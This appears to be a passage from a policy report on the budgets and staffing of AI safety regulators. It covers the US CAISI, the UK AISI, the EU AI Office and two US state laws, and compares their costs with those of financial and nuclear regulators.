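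That mandate could also grow. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a wider AI bill that would write the centre into law, override many state AI laws and add safety provisions for frontier models. If the centre had to carry out those provisions, even a well-founded estimate of its present needs would soon be too low.

### Money without published results

By the autumn of 2026, the centre had problems that more money alone would not solve. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director alongside his main job. Other staff have also left. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre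 had stopped publishing.

The centre's place in government is also uncertain. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

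Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since the White House could increase the centre's budget and still keep its findings private. The move would also make the accounts harder to read. If the three officials stayed on NIST's payroll while working at the White House, CAISI's budget would include people who no longer ran the centre from day to day. If the White House paid them, part of the cost of supervising the centre would not appear in NIST's accounts.

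The Associated Press's estimate that the American budget is one-eighth of the British one is consistent with UK AISI's planned £60 million (about $80 million) for 2026/27. With IFP's figure of $15 million, the ratio would be closer to one-fifth. If Congress provided the full $27 million, the centre would have about a third of UK AISI's 2026/27 budget, but only about a fifth of the £100 million that UK AISI might receive the following year.

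These ratios compare spending, so they become much less informative when one of the bodies stops publishing. CAISI may have continued to test models and sent the results privately to officials who used them, or it may have tested far fewer models because it had lost its director and some of its staff. Its $10 million appropriation would be the same in both cases, though in the second the government would have paid for capacity that the centre could not use.

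The lack of published reports also weakens the case for the 2027 increase. NIST asked Congress to judge the extra $16 million by the number of reports the centre publishes, and the centre then stopped publishing them. If it publishes none in 2027, it will miss its target no matter how many models it tests.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking a test for mistakes, and another government may have to pay for the same work again. Some findings should stay private, such as instructions that would help someone make a weapon. But the centre could still publish how many models it tested, which subjects it covered and how much staff time it used, and give the sensitive results to Congress in confidence. Appropriators could then see whether the centre published few reports because it lacked money, staff or permission.

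## Staffing under a binding law: the EU AI Office

UK AISI and CAISI rely on developers' cooperation, but the EU's AI Office has been able to compel it since 2 August 2026, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. The office is therefore the best case for studying what a binding law adds to the cost of testing. Its staff numbers are easier to find than its budget, so most of the evidence is about staffing.

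### What each power requires

The office's powers escalate, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model. An engineer has to decide what to ask for and then read the answer, and a lawyer has to make sure the request would survive a challenge in court.

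A first round of requests need not take many people. Transformer counted 27 companies that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, by mid-September 2025. If one person needed six weeks to draft a request to one company, read the reply and ask one set of further questions, the whole round would take 162 weeks of work, or less than a year for four people. Pursuing incomplete answers could take much longer.

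The workload also depends on how many companies stay outside the code. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask other companies for information more often and in more detail. Meta was the most prominent company outside the code when Christoph wrote in May 2026. One uncooperative developer could easily take up more staff time than several signatories.

If the documents don't provide enough information, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access through an API (a connection for running the model remotely) or by other means, and can ask for source code. An evaluation needs the same kinds of engineers and subject specialists as UK AISI's tests, but it probably takes more of their time, because a regulator that intends to act on a finding has to document the test well enough to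 defend it against the developer's lawyers, while a voluntary tester can send the developer a rough finding and discuss it. Handling source code also requires secure computers and strict controls on who can use them.

Article 93 lets the office require a developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw it from the market. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer makes promises there, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This saves the cost of a court case, but someone with technical skill then has to check, perhaps for years, that the developer keeps its promises.

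The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company facing a fine of that size can afford to spend far more on lawyers and experts than the office can.

The AI Office can draw on the rest of the Commission. The law firm CMS expected it to work closely with other departments, such as the competition department, partly because it lacked some of the investigative powers that the Commission has under its laws on online platforms. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports, however, that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. The real cost of a case could therefore include investigators and competition lawyers elsewhere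 in the Commission who are not part of the AI Office's headcount.

The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that cases will overlap. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others, but none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year. If the AI Office opened one case a year and each lasted three years, it would have three open cases by the third year and would need more staff than in the first.

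The enforcement staff also do work that has little to do with the risks of frontier models. The office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It enforces the rules on labelling AI-generated content and the bans on practices such as harmful manipulation for these systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also runs a complaint tool for individuals and businesses, another for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The number of complaints could grow quickly, and the office has little control over it.

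### One office, several headcounts

In 2026, published figures for the AI Office's staff ranged from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they counted different parts of it.

The Commission first planned for about 100 people, 80 from elsewhere and 20 from its own staff, according to Kroet (2024) in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. By May 2024 the target was more than 140, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The office took about two years to reach it, partly because hiring was slow and pay was far below the industry's.

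| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | No figure |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | No figure |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | No figure | 71 in the safety and compliance units, or 36 in the safety unit alone |

The December 2024 figures come from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), in which Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, argued for more staff. The mid-2025 figure comes from data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

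Only two of the office's six units do most of the enforcement. The regulation and compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, and the AI safety unit assesses the most advanced models. The other four mostly promote research and the use of AI. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) tasked the office from the start with both enforcing the Act and speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI, including by working with start-ups.

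In late July 2026, the two enforcement units had a total of 71 people, about half of the office's 140 staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Dividing the office's workload under the Act by all 140 would therefore understate the workload per person by about half.

The enforcement staff has grown faster than the rest of the office. If Voss counted roughly the same group as Politis, it grew from 30 to 71 in about 19 months, while the rest of the office grew from about 55 to about 70.

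The two figures for the safety unit are harder to reconcile. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that the unit had more than 40 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A few weeks or months later, Stan (2026) reported 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A few people may have left, or Virkkunen may have included seconded experts or trainees. The difference matters little for a budget. The two units had 71 people in total, so the compliance unit had about 35 staff on Stan's figure and about 30 on Virkkunen's.

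Planned recruits are also easy to count twice. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. On 31 July, McNeil described an expansion of the office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts. If so, most of the 38 had not started work when enforcement began.

An earlier plan may overlap with them too. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the office wanted another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's guidance. Some of the 53 could have come from transfers within the Commission, which would explain why the later figures are lower. The purpose of the posts matters more than the exact number, because if the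 Commission created them for new duties, they will do little to relieve the people who supervise frontier models.

If the two units gained 40 people and lost none, they would have about 111 staff by the end of 2027. That number would include people who work on chatbot labels and banned practices. It would leave out the office's lead scientific adviser, lawyers elsewhere in the Commission, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's work. Anthropic has offered that agency access to Mythos.

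### Where the money comes from

The most commonly cited figure for the office's budget is €46.5 million. Transformer attributes it to the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and contrasts it with the £100 million with which UK AISI began. Transformer doesn't specify which years or types of spending the figure covers, but the comparison suggests that it was start-up funding rather than an annual budget.

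The office's spending per head depends heavily on the period the €46.5 million covers. If the office spent it all in one year on 125 staff, that would be €372,000 each. If it spread the money evenly over the four years from 2024 to 2027, it would have €11.6 million a year, or €93,000 each. The first figure is close to what UK AISI and CAISI spend or expect to spend per head, while the second might not cover an experienced specialist's salary and overheads. Neither figure gives the office's true cost, because some of its staff are paid from other budgets.

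Under the AI Office's founding decision, its officials, who are permanent European Commission staff, come from the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology (DG CONNECT), which already employed them for related work or moved them from other jobs. The Commission pays for other staff, such as those on contracts, with administrative money redirected from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology projects. The part of that programme set aside for AI covers operating costs. The Commission placed the office inside DG CONNECT and made it subject to DG CONNECT's annual management plan, so the office's full cost is spread over several budget lines that also pay for other things.

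In early 2024, diplomats from Denmark, Finland, Sweden and other countries asked the Commission how it would redistribute the funds. It replied that it was not counting on additional money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. The new office still had a cost, because the Digital Europe Programme also pays for cybersecurity and supercomputing, and the transferred officials had other work.

The 2027 recruits will arrive in the last year of the current EU budget, so the money to keep them depends partly on the next budget.

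National governments separately fund the authorities that enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The European Commission says these authorities need adequate resources to enforce the rules effectively. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke". This is mostly a problem for regulating ordinary AI products, but national authorities that can't do their share may turn to the AI Office for help.

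### Buying expertise from outside

The office has also paid for outside help with evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9,080,000 tender for technical help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* reported the tender's launch in summer 2025.

The Commission divided the work into six contracts. Five cover types of risk:

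- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

For each of these, contractors are to hold workshops on how harm might happen, build evaluation tools, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and keep monitoring it. The sixth contract is for software and infrastructure to run many different tests, including tests of AI agents.

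The contracts average about €1.5 million each, which is modest for a subject such as biological weapons, where a contractor has to pay for scarce specialists as well as software. If the contracts ran for three years, the whole tender would cost about €3 million a year. CAISI's 2027 request includes about $5.1 million for research contracts and outside services, on top of what the centre already spends. The European figure is a planned value, and the signed contracts may cost less.

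Like CAISI, the office still needs its own staff to judge the contractors' work. Its staff also have to decide whether the results justify action against a developer. Suitable bidders may be scarce. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the office's own unit. Many of these evaluators presumably also work for developers or would like to, so the office has to check for conflicts of interest.

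The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom it can appoint to carry out evaluations. National authorities can ask for the panel's help too (European Parliament, 2026). If each expert gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, which is less than the working time of three full-time employees. That is too little to run a continuous testing programme, so the panel is probably most useful for advising on difficult questions and issuing alerts about new risks.

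### The case for 160 supervisors

Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, the think tank's report found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain reached the number or say whether it estimated a cost.

Reaching the recommended 160 people would mean more than doubling the two enforcement units, which have 71 staff between them, or fewer if one leaves out those who work on other parts of the Act. The recommendation may seem less ambitious than it is because 160 is only slightly above the size of the whole AI Office, but the enforcement units are the proper comparison. Even if all the 2027 recruits arrive and nobody leaves, the Commission would need 49 more people in the following three years.

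Voss went further in December 2024 and asked for more than 200 people in the same two units by the end of 2025. He pointed out that the British institute already had more than 150 staff, which he called five times the EU's capacity. That comparison was unfair to the EU because he excluded AI Office staff who did not work on the Act but counted the British institute's whole staff, including policy and administrative teams. He also compared the units with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which Virkkunen had promised to expand to 200 people by the end of 2025. That team is a better match for legal work, but it oversees different companies and risks, and a fee on the platforms helps pay for it.

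Workload is another way to check the figure of 160 supervisors. Twenty-seven companies had signed the code by September 2025, so 160 supervisors would be about six per company, compared with between two and three for the present 71. Six people could include two engineers, a security specialist, a biologist, a lawyer and a case manager, which seems reasonable for a company with several frontier models but would be too many for a signatory whose models pose no systemic risk. In practice the office would concentrate on a few developers, so the right total depends heavily on how many companies build the most advanced models in 2030.

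A rough cost estimate is possible without Pour Demain's own figures. Transformer found job advertisements for the office with salaries from $55,000 to $120,000. The next table multiplies these by 1.8 to allow for benefits and overheads, as IFP did for the American centre. The last column instead uses IFP's much higher figure of $350,000 per employee. The table's amounts are in euros at Transformer's exchange rate and exclude compute and outside contractors.

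| Enforcement staff | Everyone on the lowest salary | Everyone on the highest salary | IFP's cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 (July 2026) | €6m | €13m | €21m |
| 111 (with the 2027 posts) | €9m | €20m | €33m |
| 160 (Pour Demain) | €13m | €29m | €47m |
| 200 (Voss) | €17m | €37m | €59m |

At the advertised salaries, going from 71 to 160 people would add between €7 million and €16 million a year. The true increase is probably well inside that range, because the office needs both junior and senior staff. Pay is the largest uncertainty. If the Commission had to offer salaries closer to the American assumption to fill the posts, 160 people would cost about €47 million a year. The American multiplier may also be too high for an office in Brussels.

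Virkkunen defended the Commission's present capacity in a parliamentary reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member, who had asked whether the EU had the technical means to enforce its rules after the Mythos revelations. She said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that requests for information and model access would become mandatory in August. Legal powers can reduce costs by saving staff the time they would otherwise spend persuading a developer to cooperate, but staff still have to analyse the documents they receive. The Commission's plan to add about 40 people suggests that it doesn't regard 71 as enough for its current work.

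### Disclosure laws in California and New York

A law that mainly requires disclosure needs a smaller team. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue companies that break it. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety information and incident reports, with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it. Neither state has to run its own tests of each model, so both can avoid most of the spending on engineers, compute and secure facilities that an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act would require.

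A hypothetical state team of two lawyers, two engineers and an administrator would cost $1.75 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee. Both states gave the work to existing agencies, so their actual spending may also include staff time that no separate budget line records.

Five people could check whether a developer had published its framework and reported an incident on time, and they could notice obvious gaps in the framework. They would struggle to tell whether the developer's test results were correct. In a serious dispute, the state would have to hire experts or rely on a body such as CAISI that had run its own tests on the model.

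## Comparison with financial regulators

New York put its frontier AI office inside the state's financial regulator, and people who want binding rules for AI often suggest bank supervision as a model. In both industries, a few large, complex firms account for much of the risk, and supervisors need confidential information from them, such as a bank's trading positions or a developer's unreleased models. A failure can also spread well beyond the firm responsible. A bank's collapse may cause its lenders to fail, and a fault in an AI model can affect every business that has built a product on it.

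Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. American law already does this in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. The rules would apply to a developer once its yearly spending on research or compute passed a set amount. A supervisor could then examine the whole company, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff. The government's costs would depend largely on the number of companies covered, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

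### Budgets, staff and firms

Britain has two main financial regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, which it calls "significant", and oversees the national authorities that supervise the rest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks.

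The FCA's costs and number of firms in the table below come from the FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026), and its headcount from Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510*. The PRA's final funding for 2026/27 comes from the Bank of England, and its budgeted staff and number of firms from Prudential Regulation Authority (2026). The American figures are from the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. For the euro area, the table uses the spending on significant banks reported by the ECB (2026) and the number of banks and banking groups that pay its fee.

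| Regulator | Annual cost | Staff | Firms | Cost per firm | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2025/26 | £826m | 5,510 | 35,500 | £23,000 | 0.16 |
| PRA, 2026/27 budget | £345m | 1,385 | 1,254 | £275,000 | 1.1 |
| OCC, fiscal 2025 | $1,302m | 3,482 | 1,010 | $1.3m | 3.4 |
| ECB, significant banks, 2025 | €659m | No comparable figure | 113 | €5.8m | No comparable figure |

The ECB has no comparable staff figure because its supervisory teams include people from national authorities, which mostly pay for them. Supervising a large euro-area bank therefore costs more than €5.8 million.

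The two main American securities regulators are harder to put in such a table. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had about $2.1 billion and nearly 5,000 staff in fiscal 2024. It oversees stock exchanges, investment funds, financial advisers and the disclosures of public companies, so a cost per firm would average very different kinds of work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that brokerage firms have to join, which makes it the nearest financial equivalent of the self-regulatory body some people have proposed for AI. FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year on about 3,300 firms, or over $300,000 each. Its members pay according to their revenue, number of registered staff and trading. Taxpayers don't pay for FINRA, but the SEC still needs staff to supervise it.

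Small firms lower all the whole-agency averages. More than half of the PRA's 686 deposit-takers are credit unions, which need far less attention than an international bank. The PRA's split of its costs among groups of firms gives a better idea of what a large firm costs to regulate. Eight investment firms that trade on their own account will pay a total of £13.4 million in 2026/27, or about £1.7 million each, which is six times the PRA's average cost per firm.

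The averages also change when a government wants lighter supervision. The OCC expected to have 2,767 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2026, a fifth fewer than the year before, and lists reducing the regulatory burden first among its priorities. If the number of banks stayed the same, staff per bank would fall from 3.4 to 2.7, even though supervising a bank would be no easier. The PRA is cutting about 140 posts to help pay for new technology, and it will hold its formal review meeting on each firm every two years.

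Cost per employee varies much less than cost per firm. It is about £150,000 at the FCA, £249,000 at the PRA and $374,000 at the OCC. In dollars, the highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and IFP's estimate of $350,000 for CAISI is within the range. Financial regulators are therefore a fairly good guide to what a supervisor costs, but a poor one to how many supervisors a developer needs.

A third way to compare regulators is by the size of the industry they oversee. In 2025, the ECB's fees for significant banks were €2.64 per €100,000 of the banks' assets. The OCC reports a cost of $7.14 per $100,000, although dividing its total spending by the $16.7 trillion it supervises gives $7.80. The PRA charges deposit-takers about £4.92 per £100,000 of the liabilities (mostly deposits) that it uses to set their fees. The ECB's figure is low partly because national authorities do some of the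 work and because a bank with ten times the assets doesn't need ten times as many supervisors.

All these costs are small for the industry. The ECB calculates that its fees equal 0.19 per cent of significant banks' administrative expenses and depreciation.

### Examiners inside the largest banks

Resident examiners are the regulator's employees, but they work full-time on one bank, usually from an office inside it. They read internal risk reports, meet managers and check how the bank values its trades. By contrast, regulators typically examine a small American bank every 12 to 18 months. Some AI developers have recently begun giving outside assessors a position similar to that of resident examiners.

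Regulators station dozens of examiners at the largest banks. In June 2012 Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, told the Senate banking committee that the agency had about 65 full-time examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. At the OCC's 2025 cost per employee, a team of that size would cost about $24 million a year. The Federal Reserve had its own team at the bank, so the total public cost was higher.

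Even the $24 million figure leaves out much of the support examiners need. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026), 66 per cent of the OCC's employees are bank examiners. The others include the lawyers, economists and managers who support them. Adding a proportionate share of these staff to a team of 65 examiners would bring it to about 98 employees and raise its cost to $37 million.

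The PRA has an even smaller share of its staff in direct bank supervision. In 2025/26, 275 of its about 1,520 FTE staff supervised UK deposit-takers, while 233 were risk specialists and 270 worked on policy (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). An AI supervision budget that covered only the staff who deal with developers would leave out similar specialists and policy staff.

A large resident team doesn't guarantee good supervision. Curry was testifying because traders in JPMorgan's London office had made losses that eventually passed $6 billion, and the examiners had not prevented them. The OCC chose to send 65 people, and it is hard to say whether more examiners or better information would have helped.

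The ECB relies less than American regulators on people stationed at banks. In 2025, it spent €258.0 million on supervision from its own offices and €104.5 million on inspections at banks. The ECB's approach may suit AI better, because evaluators can test a model remotely. Inspectors would still need to visit to check physical security or to see how staff handle an unreleased model.

### How a levy works

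The ECB, the OCC and both British regulators get most or all of their money from the firms they supervise. The ECB charges for each year after it ends, so the fee reflects what it actually spent. For the 2025 fee, banks that had to submit figures on their assets and risks did so by 11 November 2025. The ECB published the figures for all fee payers in January 2026. In March, after closing its accounts, it announced a total of €690.0 million, including fees from smaller banks, according to its *Total annual fees*. It planned to send bills in May, with payment due within 35 days.

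Each bank pays a minimum fee plus a variable fee that depends on its total assets and its total risk exposure, a measure that gives riskier assets more weight. The example below is for a hypothetical bank with 4 per cent of all significant banks' assets, or about €1 trillion, and 4 per cent of their risk exposure. It follows the method in the ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?* and uses the estimated costs for 2026.

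| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated cost of supervising significant banks | €677.0m |
| Minimum fee (10% of the cost, divided equally among 113 payers) | €0.6m |
| Left for variable fees once all banks have paid the minimum | €612.0m |
| The bank's variable fee (4% of what is left) | €24.5m |
| **The bank's total fee** | **€25.1m** |

The third line allows for nine smaller banks that pay only half the minimum. A bank with 0.1 per cent of the assets (about €25 billion) and 0.1 per cent of the risk exposure would pay €1.2 million. The larger bank is 40 times its size but pays only about 21 times as much, because both banks' fees include the same minimum.

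Financial regulators differ in whether they use fines to reduce the fees they charge firms. The FCA needs £788.9 million for 2026/27, but it will use £72.4 million of penalties to reduce fees, so firms will pay £716.5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final regulated fees and levies for 2026/27* (2026). The ECB collected €28.5 million in penalties in 2025 and used none of it to lower its fees. The ECB's approach would be safer for AI, because a regulator that kept the money from fines would have a financial reason to impose them. With only a few developers to regulate, one large fine could exceed the regulator's annual budget.

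A levy can give a regulator a steadier income than CAISI has. The OCC receives no money from Congress and gets about 94 per cent of its funding from assessments that banks pay twice a year. At the end of fiscal 2025 it had about $1.8 billion in unspent funds, more than it spends in a year, so a delayed federal budget would not stop its work.

But the leaders of a levy-funded agency can still shrink it. In 2025, the OCC cut its assessment rates by 30 per cent on a bank's first $40 billion of assets and by 22 per cent on assets above that, according to regreport.info's *OCC cuts assessment rates for national banks, federal savings associations* (2025). It also cut its hourly charge for special examinations from $176 to $137. The OCC kept the lower assessment rates for 2026 (*Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*).

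Another problem with having only a few payers is that each departure adds more to the others' bills. If a bank paying an average fee left the ECB's 113 payers, the others would each pay about 1 per cent more to raise the same total. If six AI developers shared a levy equally and one left, the other five would each pay 20 per cent more.

### Applying the ratios to six developers

The next table applies each ratio to six frontier developers, converting costs at $1.33 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro. The last row assumes each developer has as many resident examiners as JPMorgan had in 2012, at the OCC's 2025 cost per employee.

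| Ratio | Cost per developer | Cost for six | Staff for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA average | $31,000 | $0.2m | 1 |
| PRA average | $366,000 | $2.2m | 7 |
| OCC average | $1.3m | $7.7m | 21 |
| PRA, eight investment firms | $2.2m | $13m | No figure |
| ECB, significant banks | $6.9m | $41m | No figure |
| OCC examiners at JPMorgan | $24m | $146m | 390 |

The highest estimate is nearly 800 times the lowest. The three agency averages are implausibly low, since one person could not reasonably be expected to supervise six frontier developers, and even the OCC's average includes hundreds of small banks. The remaining estimates range from $13 million to $146 million, and including support staff would raise the top to about $220 million. CAISI's requested $27 million and UK AISI's planned $80 million or so for 2026/27 are both within that range, so we can't tell from these ratios which budget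 is closer to what the work requires.

Some of the ratios also count only part of a firm's supervision. A large British bank answers to both the PRA and the FCA, and JPMorgan had examiners from the Federal Reserve as well as the OCC. An AI developer might also deal with a cybersecurity agency or a data protection regulator, but a single AI supervisor would have to do more of the work itself.

Scaling by the size of the company doesn't narrow the range. At the ECB's 0.19 per cent of expenses, a developer that spent $10 billion a year would pay $19 million, and six such developers would pay $114 million in total. But Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose yearly turnover is more than €300 billion. If half of that went on comparable expenses, the same percentage would come to €285 million for one developer, mostly because of Alphabet's search and advertising businesses.

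Scaling by number of employees gives an answer at the other extreme. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, and the OCC had one examiner there for every 4,000 of them. At that rate, a developer with 8,000 employees would get two examiners. This is probably far too few, because a small team can build a model that creates serious risks. Assets and staff numbers help predict how much damage a bank could do, but no one has shown that they help predict how much an AI developer could do.

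Cost per firm can also be misleading because much of a regulator's work serves all firms at once, and a regulator with only six firms has fewer to share that cost. The ECB spent €346.3 million on direct supervision of significant banks in 2025, or about €3.1 million each. It spent almost as much, €327.3 million, on shared tasks such as statistics, legal services and support for its supervisory board. Directly supervising six firms at the ECB's rate would cost €18 million. If the regulator also needed a tenth of the ECB's shared services, the total would be €51 million, compared with €35 million if it spent the ECB's average total per bank on each firm.

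### Settled rules and unsettled tests

Bank supervisors begin with information that AI supervisors don't have. Banks report their capital, loans and losses in standard formats, so a supervisor can compare one bank with another and with its own past results. The PRA's regular data requests to deposit-takers covered 760 templates at the end of 2025, which the banks filled in themselves. The OCC rates each bank's overall condition from 1 to 5, taking into account its capital, assets, management, earnings, cash and exposure to market changes. In 2025, the ECB could run 96 banks through the same type of stress test, which estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe downturn.

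AI has no agreed measure of this kind. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the dangerous properties of models as "murky and contested" and say researchers disagree about how to measure them. An AI supervisor therefore has to pay for research that bank supervisors finished long ago.

Legal powers also save bank supervisors work. A bank needs a licence to operate, and its supervisor can demand records and order changes without first going to court. This probably helps explain why the PRA had only 28 people in enforcement in 2025/26 and about 1,520 in its other work. The FCA, which also pursues scams and market abuse, had 774 people in enforcement and market oversight. An AI regulator with weak powers might need a larger legal team to get the same cooperation, or it might have so little to enforce that it spends almost nothing on lawyers.

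Financial regulators keep writing and interpreting rules long after they are founded, so an AI regulator would probably still need a policy team after its first few years. The OCC, founded in 1863, used 331 FTE to write and interpret rules in fiscal 2025. The ECB spent €191.7 million, or 28 per cent of its supervision budget, on policy, advice and regulation. The PRA grew from 1,182 FTE in 2014/15 to 1,527 in 2025/26. In a letter to a member of Parliament, Woods (2025), then the PRA's chief executive, attributed the growth in its staff partly to Brexit and to new duties under a 2023 law.

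These differences seem to make AI supervision more expensive, at least at first. Developers release new models every few months, whereas a bank's business usually changes more slowly. Compute adds an expense with no close equivalent in bank supervision, although the ECB spends heavily on its own computer systems.

There are also good reasons to expect AI supervision to be cheaper. Supervising six developers takes far fewer people than supervising a thousand banks, and an AI regulator would not need offices in 50 cities, as the OCC has. A bank examiner has to judge thousands of different loans, while an evaluator can run the same test on every developer's models and reuse it on the next version. Much of this testing is also easier to automate than a meeting with a bank's managers.

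The FCA's experience suggests that automation may not reduce a regulator's total budget. The FCA used automation to cut the time needed to process less complex supervisory cases from four hours to six minutes, yet its headcount rose by 131 in 2025/26 and its operating costs by £28.7 million. It was also taking on new responsibilities for cryptoassets and "buy now, pay later" loans, so at least some of the time saved probably went into other supervision.

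## Comparison with nuclear, aviation, medicines and online safety regulators

A bank supervisor's accounts give a cost per firm. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines also decide whether a product may be built or sold, and some of them publish figures that help estimate the cost of one decision. Online platforms don't need approval before they launch. But the European Commission publishes detailed accounts of its work on very large platforms, and some of their owners, such as Google and Meta, also build AI models.

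### Reactors: billing by the hour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges applicants for its employees' time. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) set the rate at $337 an hour. To get this rate, the NRC divides $788.9 million by the hours that its direct staff, mainly reviewers and inspectors, spend on regulatory work. Their pay and benefits make up $361.3 million of the total, and the rest covers managers, computers, offices and other support.

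According to the NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers*, a full-time work year has 2,087 hours, but leave, training and administration reduce direct work to 1,481. At $337 an hour, each direct employee costs about $499,000 a year. Dividing the same spending by all staff, including managers and administrators, gives about $300,000 per person. An AI regulator could budget with either method, but applying the higher figure to all staff would count the support staff twice.

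The hourly rate rose from $318 in 2025 even though the spending it covers fell by $26.9 million. It rose mainly because the agency expected to have 121 fewer direct staff, and so fewer hours over which to spread its overheads. A small AI regulator could have the same problem, since it would need secure computers and a finance team whether it had 30 evaluators or 100.

Since 1 October 2026, the NRC has also capped what it charges for each type of case. The table combines the hours and contract costs in the work papers with the caps in the final rule. A topical report covers one technical subject, such as a method of safety analysis, and later applications can cite the report.

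| NRC review | Staff hours | Outside contracts | Maximum fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reactor design | 90,700 | $3.0m | $33.6m |
| Design that builds on an approved one | 47,700 | $0.8m | $16.8m |
| Construction permit | 45,500 | $3.0m | $18.3m |
| Amendment to a certified design | 19,000 | $2.7m | $9.1m |
| Topical report | 8,000 | $0.5m | $3.2m |
| Ordinary change to an operating reactor's licence | 5,000 | $0.5m | $2.2m |

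These caps probably understate the cost of a difficult case. The NRC based them on past reviews but removed outliers and assumed it would become more efficient. If a review goes over the cap and the applicant is not at fault, the applicant doesn't pay the difference. The caps also exclude meetings before the application. Developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, which lowers the cap for a new design to $17.0 million. The review takes just as many hours, but taxpayers cover the overheads.

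Reactor reviews have been slow. The NRC's technical review of the first design by NuScale, a developer of small reactors, took about three and a half years, from 2017 to 2020. A May 2025 executive order called for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months, and the NRC plans to put such deadlines into a later rule.

Fees from nuclear companies recover $818.8 million of the agency's $971.5 million budget, or 84 per cent. Only $188.2 million comes from charges for particular reviews and inspections. Annual fees, including $5.55 million from each operating power reactor, supply the rest and pay for work such as research and rule-making.

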